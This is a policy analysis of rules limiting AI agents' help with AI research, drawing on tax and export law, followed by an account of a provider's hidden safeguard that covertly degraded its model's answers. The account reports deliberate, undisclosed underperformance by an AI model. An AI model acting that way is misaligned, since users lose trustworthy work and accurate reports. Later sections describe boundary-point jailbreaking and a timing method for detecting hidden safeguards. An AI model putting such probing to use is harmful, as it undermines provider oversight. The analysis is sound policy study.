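- **Purpose:** the user is trying to build a competing or more capable general-purpose model.
- **Scale:** the work serves a training run of more than 10^25 operations.
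- **Result:** the work makes an AI model measurably better than the user's previous one, or cheaper to train or run.
- **Novelty:** the work uses or looks for an AI method that nobody has published.

A search reranker is a small model that improves the order of a shop's search results. The hospital adapts a downloaded language model to draft letters to patients, using a ready-made training program. An interpretability study investigates what happens inside a trained model. The weather code simulates the atmosphere with ordinary physics equations. The mixed-use cluster belongs to a university where one group trains language models and the others do chemistry and engineering. "Yes" means the rule would restrict the work.

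| Case | Task | Purpose | Scale | Result | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's search reranker | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open model fine-tuned for a hospital | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Interpretability study | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Evaluation harness | No | Depends on the user | Depends on the run | No | No |
| GPU code for weather models | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
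| Scheduler for a mixed-use cluster | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the run | Yes | No |
| Student's small language model | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pretraining data filter | Yes | Depends on the user | Depends on the run | Yes | No |

The five rules do not fully agree on any of the eight cases. They come closest on the weather code, where the only doubt is whether a faster way to multiply matrices would also speed up a language model. It might, but so might improvements that aren't specific to AI, such as a faster network cable.

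The result rule restricts the reranker and the hospital's model because both are AI models that improve. Limiting the rule to general-purpose models would exempt the reranker but might not exempt the hospital's model, because a language model that has learned to write letters to patients can usually still write poems and computer code. Anthropic's help page has a similar problem. If the hospital used Claude to write the sample letters for training, its model would be one designed for open-ended text generation, which the page forbids, even though no hospital is trying to compete with Anthropic.

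The student's model counts as AI research under the task rule because the student is building a pretraining pipeline, with the same steps as a laboratory's and often the same free software. Scale is a much better guide in this case. The model also counts as a gain under the result rule because each attempt improves on the last, even if the final version can barely produce a complete sentence.

Even complete information about the scheduler's code would not settle the matter, because every group on the cluster benefits from it. A rule that restricted help only when most of the cluster's time goes to language models could miss a large gain for a language-model group, because computing time is easy to reassign. Suppose that the university has 20,000 chips and the language-model group uses 2,000 of them, a tenth of the cluster. A better scheduler raises the useful work of the whole cluster by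 5 per cent, which is like adding 1,000 chips. If the university gives all of the extra time to the language-model group, that group has 50 per cent more computing power.

Whether the evaluation harness and the data filter count as AI research depends on facts outside the code, such as whether an insurer or a laboratory is running the harness. A filter that removes badly written web pages could serve a search engine as well as a language model. If a laboratory uses it for pretraining, it is probably among the more valuable items on the list, since models learn from whatever the filter leaves in. Yet it would not count as AI research under the novelty rule, because researchers have published many such filters.

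Rule-makers can combine tests, and a rule covers more when the tests are joined with "or" than with "and". The Institute for Law & AI's paper shows this with SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered a model if it passed the compute threshold *or* was likely to perform as well as models that did, so the second test widened the law. The final version covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million, so the second test narrowed it. A rule that applied only when both the task and scale tests were met would exempt the student, and would exempt the university's scheduler unless a very large run used the cluster. It would give sensible answers for most of the eight cases. But the provider would need to know the size of the run as well as the task, and the recipient would have to supply that figure. The laboratory that finds a fault on 64 chips and uses the repair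 on 8,192 could also still get help, provided it asked about the small run.

A rule that combined task and purpose would have to rely on the user's honesty. That may be acceptable for a company that has signed a contract and could lose its access. It is weaker protection against a government that has decided to cheat, because the people writing its requests will know what to leave out.

### Safety research

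Safety research is the hardest case for all five rules. Its aim is to keep AI models from doing harm, but it uses the same models, clusters and software as research that makes them more capable. For example, a researcher might test whether a language model is less dangerous when its training data contains nothing about making biological weapons. The researcher writes a filter to remove such texts, trains one model with the filter and another without it, and compares their answers to a set of questions. This takes a pretraining pipeline, distributed training infrastructure and an evaluation harness. A laboratory testing whether removing badly written pages makes a model more capable would do the same work with a different filter.

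Interpretability is further from Anthropic's list because much of it needs no training. But its findings can serve both safety and capabilities. If a researcher finds which internal signals precede a mistake in a model's code, a safety team can use them to detect problems, and a product team can use them to make the model a better programmer. Asking about purpose does not settle which aim the research serves, since the same person may want both.

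*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes the border between frontier model development and other AI research, including much safety research, as "extremely blurry, if it exists at all". Its author had talked to many friends who do safety-motivated work. Almost none could tell whether the new safeguard would affect them, so they were very hesitant to use the model. This was a small, informal sample on the day after the launch, and part of the worry was that the safeguard was hidden. If refusals were visible, researchers would know when a request had been blocked, but they still wouldn't know beforehand whether they could plan a year's work around the agent.

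The rule could exempt safety research. Anthropic's 14-day rule for its own staff does this by leaving out work on alignment, security and safety. This kind of exemption lists fields by name, and anyone working in them may use the agent fully.

Names such as "alignment" are a weak guide because some methods serve both safety and commercial purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of which answer is better. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop it to get machines to do what people want, and it then became a standard step in turning a pretrained model into a commercial product. Under an exemption for alignment, a recipient could have used an agent for all of that work without lying, because a model that follows instructions better is both better aligned and more useful. A less scrupulous recipient could also rename its teams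 to qualify for the exemption.

Exempting individual projects would be more precise. A research group would describe its question, list its members and the models they will use, and state how much computing the work needs. Once somebody had approved the project, the provider would no longer have to decide whether each request about a training loop was for safety research. It would only have to check the sender's identity to confirm that the request came from the project.

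The approval could also limit the amount of computation. If each of the two models in the weapons filter experiment has 1 billion adjustable numbers and trains on 20 billion word fragments, the whole experiment needs about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/40,000 of the European threshold. A project limit of 10^21 would let the group repeat it a few times. The limit would prevent a dishonest group from training a large model under the exemption, but the group could still use its allowance to choose data for that model, since laboratories also use small experiments for that purpose.

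Some safety questions need large models, because some behaviour appears only in capable ones, and a strict limit on model size would rule those projects out. Approval also takes time, and while a large laboratory can fill in the forms, a student may just use another model rather than wait. Once a group publishes its findings, anybody can use them to build a more capable model, with or without an agent.

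Someone would have to decide which projects qualify for an exemption. Neither the applicant nor the provider is well placed to decide alone, because the applicant gains from a broad exemption and a provider that sells its own models may gain from a narrow one, especially when the applicant works for a rival.

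## What have tax and export law learned from drawing similar lines?

Deciding which projects qualify for a safety exemption would be similar to work that tax inspectors already do. Many governments give companies a tax break for research, and software companies sometimes claim the tax break for work that turns out to be ordinary programming. Export officials and the agencies that fund research on dangerous germs have drawn similar lines, for reasons closer to those for limiting AI.

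### Judging the project before the task

The usual starting point is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for government statisticians from an organisation of mostly rich countries. Work counts as research and development only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new to the whole industry, so copying a competitor's product does not count.
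- **Creative:** it rests on ideas that are not obvious.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can tell at the start exactly what will come of it, or how much time and money it will take.
- **Systematic:** it has a plan and a budget, and somebody keeps records.
- **Transferable or reproducible:** other researchers could repeat it, even if only colleagues within the company ever see the results.

To count as research, a software project must also depend on a scientific or technological advance. The OECD includes new programming languages and operating systems, search engines built on original technology, and more efficient algorithms based on new techniques. It excludes websites made with existing tools, business software written by known methods, and new features for existing programs. Routine debugging counts only if it is done before the end of the experimental stage.

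Most of the tasks that agents do for AI laboratories would fail these criteria if judged one at a time. The OECD avoids this problem by assessing the project first. Under its *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, code counts as R&D, however routine, if the whole project is research, the project needs the software, and the software serves only that project. A laboratory's repair to its data loader would qualify as part of a research project to train a new kind of model, but the retailer's identical repair would not if its recommendation model used only known methods.

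The OECD wants companies to divide the cost of software that serves several purposes. For the university cluster where the language-model group uses a tenth of the chips, a statistician could count a tenth of the cost of a new scheduler as language-model research. A provider can't divide its help this way, because it has to either help repair the scheduler or refuse.

The draft also goes through a machine learning project stage by stage. Preparing data counts as research only if it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project. Building the model is in most cases "experimental development" at best, even if the staff call it research, because they usually take a model design from an existing library. Evaluation counts if it resolves an uncertainty that the research depends on. Maintenance is the least likely to count. The OECD adds that automation may turn much of this work into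 routine, which would cast doubt on counting it as research. That reasoning makes sense for statistics and subsidies, but it would be wrong for a limit on AI, because less model training would count as research as agents got better at it.

### The competent professional

Under the guidelines in HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a page of the British tax authority's manual, a company's work counts as research and development only if it seeks an advance in a whole field of science or technology. The company must also face a technological uncertainty, meaning that a hypothetical "competent professional working in the field" could not readily find or work out the answer. The guidelines apply to accounting periods that began after 31 March 2023.

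A competent professional would soon work out why a job hangs when 1,000 files do not divide evenly among 64 chips, but might not readily see how to keep a training run stable on a type of chip that nobody has used at that scale. Fine-tuning that doesn't change the underlying technology doesn't qualify, but combining standard parts can, if the professional could not readily see how to make them work together.

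HMRC also counts routine work as research if it directly helps to resolve the uncertainty. In one of its examples, a company runs an entirely routine computer program to search for the structures of possible new drugs, and this is research because of the search's purpose. Maintaining computers used for research counts too, as an indirect activity, so a British inspector would readily accept that an engineer who keeps a research cluster running contributes to research.

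Like the novelty rule, the test would miss a state that catches up by following published methods. It would cover a state that rediscovered a leading laboratory's secret training method, because HMRC treats work as an advance even if a competitor has already made it but kept it as a trade secret.

The line also moves over time. HMRC's *CIRD81960*, an older page on software that refers to the previous guidelines, warns that projects which once qualified may no longer do so, because solutions have since become available or easy to deduce. HMRC employs computer specialists to keep its caseworkers up to date. The specialists only advise and don't claim to be competent professionals in any particular company's project. If they disagree with the company's expert, HMRC may ask that expert to point to public information that shows why the answer was not obvious.

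### Two load balancers

Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Guidance on Four Tests for Research Credit* sets out the four tests for the American research credit. The spending must be on research "in the experimental or laboratory sense". The research must seek technological information, and the company must intend to use it for a new or improved product, process or piece of software. Finally, substantially all of the work must form part of a process of experimentation. Many software claims have trouble meeting this last test.

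Two examples in the US government's final regulations of 2016 (Federal Register, 2016) show how it works. In both, a company writes a load balancer, a program that shares out incoming web requests among several servers. The first company decides, without trying anything else, to put the program on a separate server and hand requests to the web servers in turn, a well-known method called round robin. The second company's web applications have heavy and highly variable traffic that existing algorithms cannot handle, so it designs several new algorithms and tests them systematically against each other.

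The second company passes all four tests. Its programmers' wages count as experimental spending because they are a cost of developing something whose design was uncertain. The information it wants belongs to computer science, and the load balancer is a new piece of software for its business. The company also evaluated alternatives to remove an uncertainty, which is what a process of experimentation means. The first company may well pass the other three tests, but it fails the experimentation test because it compared no alternatives.

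A provider watching a coding agent write one load-balancing routine could not tell the two companies apart, because the difference lies in what the engineers tried the week before and why they were dissatisfied with it. A tax examiner, by contrast, can ask for the test results and the minutes of the meeting where somebody chose the design.

The claim is harder to make if the load balancer only serves the company's own payroll and accounting systems. It is then internal-use software, meaning software for general and administrative functions, and must meet three more conditions. Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs Address Research Credit for Internal Use Software* lists these as innovation, significant economic risk and the lack of a suitable commercial product. The economic risk is significant if the company commits substantial resources and technical risk makes it substantially uncertain whether the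 company will recover them within a reasonable time. A company that could have bought a load balancer and used it unmodified would fail the third condition.

Congress evidently suspected that companies would claim their office software as research. The stricter rule does not apply to software that outsiders interact with, or to software that a company develops for use in its own qualified research. The regulations therefore treat internal tools differently depending on which department they serve, so a laboratory's experiment tracker faces an easier test than its staff holiday calendar.

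### Disputes and bad claims

*Audit guidelines on the application of the process of experimentation*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), sorts software activities by the risk that they are not research. Maintaining existing software, configuring a purchased program, reverse engineering, choosing between suppliers and finding bugs are rated high risk, which means that they usually fail to qualify. Examiners use the ranking to decide where to look, then study the facts of the case, and the company has to prove its claim. A provider could use an automatic classifier in the same way, to choose which accounts a person should look at rather than which requests to refuse.

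Companies have complained about the wording for years. When the Treasury was drafting the 2016 rules, two commenters asked it to drop the phrase "routine programming" from another example because they found it subjective and impossible to measure. The Treasury kept the example and replied that the company in it had failed for a different reason, namely that it had not evaluated alternatives.

The British idea of a competent professional has led to disputes over who counts as one. According to ICAEW, an accountants' institute, a former director who was not a software developer gave evidence for a software company at a tribunal. HMRC had objected to his giving evidence, but the company won. This is only one case, but it shows that the two sides can disagree about who is fit to judge the work before they discuss the work itself.

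Official figures on error cover all industries, so they are only a rough guide to software. HMRC estimated from random checks that error and fraud made up about 17 per cent of the value of claims for 2020–21, or some £1.1 billion. This includes inflated costs and invented projects as well as honest mistakes about what counts as research. HMRC says that some companies confuse the everyday meaning of research and development with the one in the guidelines. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, reports that the Treasury and the National Audit Office have also called non-compliance a significant problem. A similar error rate in an AI agreement would be worrying, since the tax system has this rate despite written definitions, specialist staff and decades of practice.

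In 2016 correspondence with the US financial regulator, quoted in the OECD's draft annex, Amazon declined to separate research from its other work. It argued that it researches, designs and maintains its services at the same time, and that any dividing line would be "imprecise". Yet Amazon's accounts also mention research tax credits, which it could hardly claim without some way of separating research from the rest. This suggests that a company can find a workable line when it has a financial incentive to do so.

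Early guidance can settle some doubtful cases. In May 2026 ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update* described an HMRC pilot that gives small and medium-sized companies free guidance on difficult parts of a claim before they submit it. A provider or a joint office could offer similar guidance to a research group that wants to know whether its next project is allowed.

### What exporters have to know

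Export law is a closer parallel, because it is meant to keep help from some users. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, controls on technical information depend partly on the stage of work the information is for. "Development" covers everything before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. "Production" covers manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system, interprets "use" as requiring all six activities unless the entry for a particular product names fewer, so a leaflet on repairs alone would normally fall outside the definition.

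These stages suit a machine tool better than a language model. A factory designs a lathe, then makes 5,000 of them. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and its developer usually starts on the next version while customers use the current one. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model is using somebody else's product and developing its own at the same time.

The regulations have another filter that would matter more for coding agents. Many entries control only the technology "required" for a product, meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance, so they exclude ordinary engineering knowledge. Applied to AI, the filter might cover a method for splitting a very large model across chips, but it would exclude the repaired data loader, the crawler and the crash diagnosis. That would suit retailers, but it would also let a state with a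 secret training programme get nearly all of its engineering help.

Fundamental research is also exempt. It is defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The exemption depends on openness rather than subject, so a university group could, without a licence, publish a much better way of training language models.

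The First Amendment is one reason not to restrict published research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recount the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and objected to needing a government licence to publish or teach it. A district court agreed that the licensing rules restrained his speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher stress that it does not bind later courts. They conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also think the First Amendment probably protects text people create with language models. An American law that required a private company to refuse help with AI research might be challenged in court, though the company is free to refuse on its own.

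Some export rules depend on what the supplier knows about the customer rather than on the stage of the work. A product that normally needs no licence may need one if the supplier knows that it will go into a missile or a chemical weapon, for example. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids the facts. The Bureau's guidance lists warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. A supplier can generally take the customer's word unless there is a warning sign, which the supplier must then look into.

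On 13 May 2025 the Bureau explained how these rules could apply to training AI models. A supplier may need a licence to send advanced chips to a data-centre company if it knows that the company will use them to train models for customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who support such training may need a licence too. Training for other purposes, such as a Chinese company's work on an ordinary commercial chatbot, fell outside the statement. The same day the Bureau said that it would not enforce a Biden administration rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models themselves. The Bureau revises its AI rules often, so a supplier would need to check the current text.

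A knowledge standard is harder to apply to a provider of coding agents than to a chip exporter. The exporter sees an order form, whereas the provider's machines process every file the agent opens. If a classifier marks a session as probable AI research and nobody reads the mark, it is unclear whether the company "knows". A rule that punished only actual knowledge would tempt companies to look less closely. The export definition counters this by counting wilful blindness as knowledge, and an agreement on AI could borrow the wording.

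### Dangerous experiments

US policy on research with dangerous germs has used three methods in little more than a decade. In 2012 the government told agencies to look for federally funded work that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce any of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine less effective. Work had to match both lists before anyone assessed how dangerous it was. This made the first check quick, but it also let an experiment on an unlisted virus go ahead however alarming its purpose.

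In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing, case by case, proposals that could be expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers saw only the proposals that funding agencies referred to them. The agencies referred only a handful, and critics suspected that they were reading the definition of such a pathogen too narrowly.

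A policy of May 2024 combined the methods, with a much longer list of agents, nine effects, and closer review for work on potential pandemic pathogens. Researchers were to check their own projects first and pass doubtful ones to their institutions. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order defined such research by its possible consequences and by seven outcomes, without a list of agents. No replacement had been published when the 120 days ran out in early September 2025, so what a laboratory must do in 2026 depends on whether one has come into force since.

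AI rules would probably go through similar changes. A list is quick to apply but goes out of date. A rule about effects covers new cases, but applying it means predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Expert review handles the hard cases if they reach the experts. Biologists also have an advantage over AI providers because a researcher has to name the virus in the grant application, while the engineer with the hanging job never has to name the model.

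### Judging afterwards

All these systems allow time for review. A tax inspector can open a claim months after the work, and a funding committee can hold up an experiment until its members have read the proposal. Both can demand records, take statements from people who risk penalties for lying, and consult specialists. A coding agent sends its model a request every few seconds, and a provider that held each doubtful request for even a day would lose customers.

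A provider could let the work through and review a sample of accounts later, as tax authorities do. This would leave most ordinary programmers alone and let a reviewer see the whole project, which the tax rules suggest is the right thing to judge. But a provider has a weaker remedy than a tax authority. HMRC can recover the money from a wrong claim with interest and add a penalty. A provider that finds out in June that it helped with a training run in March can close the account, but the user keeps the model. Later review therefore works best against users who need the agents for years and would lose more from being cut off than they would gain by cheating once.

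Companies claiming tax relief and recipients hiding AI research also have opposite incentives. A company that wants tax relief describes its work as research, keeps the evidence and submits it. If the evidence is thin, the inspector can reject the claim, and the company loses some money. A recipient that is secretly building a model wants its work to look ordinary, so it will keep poor records and write bland requests. If users had to prove that their work wasn't AI research, the burden would therefore fall mostly on honest programmers, such as those writing payroll software.

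Companies might still reveal that they are doing AI research if they describe the same work differently to the tax authority and to their coding-agent provider. A firm that claims tax relief for a new method of training large models would have trouble persuading its provider that the same engineers were doing ordinary coding. Tax records are normally confidential, so comparing the two statements would require the firm's consent, which the provider could seek in advance through its contract. This check wouldn't work for a government laboratory, which has no tax to reclaim.

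## What happened when a provider restricted AI research use?

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to recognise when people were using its newest model for AI research. It had only seconds to judge each request because the model was already answering it. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when it identified a request as AI research, but it ended this secrecy after about two days.

### The paragraph on page 13

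Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but with more safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic named three areas that the new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. On average, these safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

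The announcement left out a fourth area. On page 13 of a system card of more than 300 pages, Anthropic disclosed that it had also limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, without another model taking over, but it would answer less well and the user would not be notified.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, most of it from fewer than one organisation in 1,000. Anthropic didn't explain whether "traffic" meant requests, sessions or amounts of text, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent of sessions. People who read the card closely could learn that the policy existed, but users couldn't find out whether it had affected a particular answer.

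### How to weaken an answer

Anthropic gave three examples of its methods. The simplest is prompt modification, in which the provider's software changes the request before the model reads it. For example, the software might add an instruction, hidden from the user, to give only general advice.

A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can run the model on examples with and without a certain behaviour, average the numbers for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that roughly corresponds to the behaviour. While the model is answering, the software adjusts the numbers at one layer:

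h′ = h + a × v

where h is the original list of numbers, v is the steering vector and a sets the strength of the push. A negative value of a pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If one layer contains a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, about 67 million in all, a common type of add-on for it has 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many. A provider could train an add-on to make answers on one subject worse and switch it on only for flagged requests.

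Anthropic did not disclose which of these it used on Fable 5 or how much worse the answers became. In the revised card, it did report that early prototypes repeatedly made the model's reasoning fail. Anthropic, which studies the possible welfare of its models, recorded this as apparent distress, and it reports that the launched version did not increase these signs. The reasoning failures alone suggest that it is difficult to weaken a model at one subject without side effects.

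Some press reports confused this first version with its replacement. In Fortune's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that a researcher building an AI with Fable 5 would have got a less capable model by default, which is how the second version works. In the card's changelog for 11 June, Anthropic says it changed the description to a safeguard "that triggers fallback to an Opus model", and elsewhere it calls the first version a "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* described the hidden weakening as something Anthropic "had planned", but the card refers to a version the company launched, so the weakening was probably in use for about two days.

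Users whose requests go to Opus 4.8 get that model's best attempt and know which model answered, while users of a weakened Fable 5 get an answer that is worse by an unknown amount, from a model that cost about twice as much as Opus.

### Anthropic's reasons

The first reason Anthropic gave was safety. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) had judged the risks from its own models to be low in each priority area, with the caveat that "acceleration dynamics" were difficult to analyse. The June card raised the same concern about developers with weaker safeguards, though Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. In the original passage, Anthropic also said it was acting now because recent models had become able to speed up their own development.

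Other parts of the card make the danger sound less urgent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and that AI help fell well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. This is consistent with the safety reason, because help may be worth withholding long before it doubles anyone's pace. Anthropic also found that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement, and the examples in its description of the safeguard are engineering tasks.

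The second reason was enforcement. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But such terms mainly restrain customers who intend to follow them, and Anthropic argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. The argument is strong when a laboratory uses a false name or is in a country where Anthropic is unlikely to win a lawsuit.

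Anthropic gave a third reason only after the backlash. It told Fortune that the United States and its allies had an edge in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them. It didn't want Claude to erode that edge, for instance by optimising chips adversaries had developed. This helps explain why the card lists AI chip design among its examples, but not why the safeguard also applied to American researchers, unless Anthropic doubted that it could tell who its customers were.

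Many critics suspected a commercial motive, and Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch. In its February report, Anthropic argued that being a frontier company lets it work out safety practices that competitors can copy and gives it credibility with governments, though it did not want to keep this position at all costs. A company that believes its position helps safety will tend to see protecting its lead as partly a safety measure, which makes a commercial motive hard to separate from the others. Outsiders can't identify the motive from the rule, because a company that cared only about profit could have written the same one.

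### What the critics objected to

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. His worry went far beyond the 0.03 per cent. If an engineer asks Fable 5 to speed up training code and it finds a 10 per cent improvement, there may be no better solution, or the model may have missed one, as models often do. With a hidden safeguard, the provider may also have held back a better answer, and the engineer has no way of finding out.

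Researchers who test models had a similar problem, because an academic who measured Fable 5 on machine learning tasks could have published a weakened model's scores without knowing it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the restriction would hinder academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research.

Lambert accepted that Anthropic had every right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even though they were frustrating, and asked why it had not built one for AI research too. He thought treating AI research differently made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position.

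*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected that users can't complain about a mistaken flag they never see. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, and they improved after users complained. The essay also warned that Anthropic could gradually widen a hidden rule without anyone outside noticing, since users would only see the model getting somewhat worse.

An example from biology shows how visible errors help. The Understanding AI article reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch produced a notice that Opus 4.8 would answer instead. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. If the safeguard had made the answer a little worse without a notice, probably nobody would have reported it.

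Other critics were more concerned about power. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else could use it. The frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

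That last step does not follow, because a second laboratory could use the best model to build a better one. This would advance the frontier, and the promise would then pass to the new leader. Howard's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer, and Anthropic's later 14-day rule for its own staff addresses little of it.

Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI start-up, said that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use talk of safety to justify monopolies. A foreign government would have more reason than Ball to be suspicious, because it would depend on a provider that answers to another state.

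Some objections did not match the rule's published scope. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would become "a bit dumber" when it helped with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. The card mentioned only the development of frontier language models, so the rule should not have covered most medical projects, although the separate biology safeguard caught many of them. But because the AI research safeguard was hidden, Neyshabur could not have checked whether it affected such work.

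### The case for hiding it

Some of Anthropic's defenders argued that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, not an unrestricted Mythos 5, so users who got weaker help on a few requests still gained on all the others. A company is also entitled to stop its rivals from using its product against it. But even some defenders of the restriction thought hiding it was a serious mistake, because a rule that affects very few people can make far more people nervous.

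There is also a security argument for secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* refers to boundary-point jailbreaking, a method the UK's AI Security Institute published for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. An automatic search sends a prompt, checks whether the classifier flags it, then changes the wording and tries again, keeping the versions that come closest to getting through. A visible notice shows after every attempt whether the prompt was flagged. If the only sign of a flag is a slightly worse answer, the search has much less information to work with.

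Some readers of the essay doubted that this would stop a serious opponent. One thought Chinese laboratories would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another asked how they would recognise a weakened answer if they had never seen a full-strength one. Both could be right, depending on the task. A laboratory could submit the same GPU routine many times, sometimes among files that mention a language model and sometimes among files for a weather forecast, and time the code that came back. It would have found the safeguard if the code was consistently slower when the files mentioned a language model. Weakened advice about which experiment to run next would be much harder to recognise, because there is no code to time.

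The essay also describes it as puzzling that Anthropic hid this safeguard but not the seemingly more important one for cyberattacks. One possible reason is that hidden errors are especially dangerous in security work. A defender who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws and gets a deliberately poor search may conclude that the software is safe.

### From hidden to visible

Late on Wednesday, 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the fuller statement that the company's developer team posted. Starting that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology. Developers who use Claude through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, would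 get a refusal that included the reason.

The statement also explained why Anthropic had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

A visible rule has to flag more requests than a hidden one to catch the same work, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how much it looks like frontier model development, and a provider with a hidden safeguard flags everything above 90. Once the flags become visible, a determined user can rename files and remove every mention of language models until the request gets through. If this usually lowers the score by 30 points, the provider has to flag everything above 60 to catch the same work. The visible rule would then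 flag a retailer's data loader that scores 70, which the hidden rule let through.

Anthropic warned of this at the time, telling Fortune that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised card, it admitted that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and promised to work on precision afterwards.

The revised card no longer contains the estimate of 0.03 per cent, and Anthropic did not replace it with a figure for the visible version. Anthropic also changed the reassurance next to it, from saying that the interventions would not affect the vast majority of *coding work* to saying that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of *AI development or research*. The new claim is much bolder, since AI research is a small part of all coding and the part most likely to set off the classifier. It is also odd that Anthropic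 made this claim just after replacing a narrow rule with a wider one.

One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon encountered a visible safeguard after asking Fable 5 to check and try to correct possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The request went to Opus 4.8, with a notice of the switch. The reader thought the answer was so good that they would not have noticed the change otherwise. The task was very different from building a pretraining pipeline, but this is only one report, and the reader did not say which category the notice listed.

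The change partly satisfied some critics. Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said this did not fully restore trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought dropping the whole category would have been much better.

### What a flagged user still gets

Opus 4.8 is a strong coding model, so falling back to it harms an honest programmer much less than a refusal would. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test based on real repairs to software projects, Fable 5 solved 80 per cent of the problems and Opus 4.8 solved 69 per cent. The gap was wider on the hardest part of FrontierCode, where Fable 5 scored 29 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 13 per cent.

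A fallback also leaves considerable help for someone who really is building a model. In June, Anthropic reran its training speed-up test after correcting a measurement error. Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times as fast on average, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one further round of improvements because it judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which averaged 51 times. An engineer who kept telling Opus 4.8 to continue might therefore narrow the gap.

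Anthropic's results also suggest how often visible safeguards can interrupt coding. In 21 per cent of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, a safeguard stopped Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84 per cent overall, compared with 88 for Mythos 5 and 83 for Opus 4.8, so the interruptions appear to have removed most of its advantage over the older model. Anthropic doesn't break these interruptions down by category. The safeguard for AI development probably caused none of them, because when the company first published the card, that safeguard was still hidden and did not switch models. But a recipient state that had paid for the best available coding help would have reason to complain about a similar rate of interruptions, whatever their category.

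### The rule in November 2026

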